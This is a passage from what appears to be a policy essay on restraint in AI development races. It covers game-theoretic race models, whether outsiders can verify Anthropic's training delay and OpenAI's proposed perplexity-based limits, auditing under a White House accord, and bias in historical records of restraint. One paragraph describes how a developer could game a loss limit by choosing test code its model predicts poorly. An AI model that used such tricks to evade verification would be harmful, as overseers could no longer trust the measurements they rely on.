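s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.1 without falling behind, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can be completely safe.

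The result changes if the teams know less. The next table assumes that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 33% |
| Both | 52% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In this example, most of the increase comes from teams learning about their own capabilities. Learning about a rival's capabilities slightly increases the danger when enmity is complete and slightly reduces it when enmity is milder.

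These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one race with one winner, the smallest advantage wins outright, and every precaution slows a team down. They also assume that the teams cannot punish each other, make a deal or stop.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states instead of teams and varies how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory, and such races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close take more risks. If Amodei's account of the gaps is right, the concern between American companies, and perhaps between the United States and China, is that revealing capabilities would lead them to take more risks.

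In related models, restraint also depends on the gap between the rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that needs no outside enforcement, in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

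These results concern a different kind of information from the earlier case for detection, so the two are consistent. A seismometer near a test site helps show whether a state has broken a limit, whereas a published capability score shows how strong a developer is even if it has complied. Rivals would do best with monitoring that confirms each has kept to the limit without revealing how close behind a rival is, but many measures of AI progress reveal both.

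### What outsiders can check today

#### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for a law to slow the most advanced AI development and listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend.

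An outsider has no obvious way to check this, because Anthropic's data centres will be busy in December whatever they are computing, and a run that began early would look like permitted work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other steps. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has kept its pause on general releases of new frontier models. Outsiders may learn from former colleagues and job profiles that it has moved more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work. Only someone inside could confirm that it waits fourteen days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

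The delay also sets progress back by less than six weeks, because research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, probably a slight underestimate. The fourteen-day wait, which outsiders cannot see, would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

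Anthropic's delay is not yet tacit restraint in the full sense. The company could have started training and stood to gain by it, but its decision did not depend on a rival doing the same. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) records that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay cost the company.

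#### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next small piece of text, called a token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls as a model improves.

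OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

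Companies cannot directly compare their scores. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, a company that divides it into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.70 per token, and one that divides it into 140 reports 0.50. The companies also test on different code. A developer that wanted to keep training would have a reason to test on code that its model predicts poorly, because a higher loss would keep the model on the permitted side of the limit.

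An evaluator could solve much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. It would need access to each model right after pretraining, before most of the company's staff had used it. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays on the limits names an outside verifier.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan fears that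 companies would respond to a limit on loss by expanding reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

That would be displacement, and there is some evidence of how large it could be. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best such models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold once a cap had pushed all the effort into other methods.

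Publishing the scores also has a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race models, such information is safest when it shows that the competitors are far apart.

#### The White House accord and the Trump–Xi guardrails

American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators who work inside companies and have the same kind of access as employees. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls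 are due a month later.

The public will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. How much the auditor can learn will depend on its access and on standards that do not exist yet, and METR's experience suggests that the public may see only the conclusions. The Chinese government would also have to trust auditors whom its American rivals had chosen and paid. The accord may help the American companies restrain one another, but it offers Beijing little evidence that they are doing so.

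Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies what would count as a breach, so outsiders have nothing to check. A shared principle may lead to a limit later, but it does not yet give the two governments the clear line that Schelling thought tacit restraint required.

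The clearest examples of restraint over AI so far come from companies, not states. They show how hard it is to verify such restraint even within one country, where a government could pass a law and send in inspectors. They cannot show how long mutual restraint between the United States and China would last, because neither country has clearly begun to hold back.

### Cases missing from the record

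The historical record is also biased evidence on whether hidden acts make restraint less stable. Historians do not know about breaches that nobody discovered, and they tend to overlook restraint that held, because it left no crisis to study.

Suppose that rivals held back from a visible act in 100 cases and from a hidden act in another 100, and that restraint failed in 40 of each. Historians learn of all 40 visible failures but only four of the hidden ones, and they notice ten of the 60 successes in each group. In their records, restraint fails in 40 of 50 visible cases (80 per cent) but only four of 14 hidden ones (29 per cent). Restraint over hidden acts would look much more stable, though the true failure rates were equal. If historians noticed only one of the hidden successes, both recorded rates would be 80 per cent.

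The collapse of restraint over visible acts is weaker evidence against the argument about AI than it may seem, because the record of restraint is incomplete. The nuclear moratorium and the halt in anti-satellite tests drew attention partly because they ended in visible explosions and debris. Nobody can count the occasions on which a government considered a secret programme and decided against it because its rival seemed to be holding back.

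A fairer test would start with a list of acts that rivals were able to carry out, chosen without regard to what happened next, and then search the archives for each one. The evidence can take decades to emerge. The world knew little about the Soviet germ-weapons programme until Pasechnik defected, and had no official Soviet record of compliance with the 1958 moratorium until Russia published its list of tests in the 1990s. AI developers could make the work easier by keeping complete records of their training runs in a form they cannot later alter.
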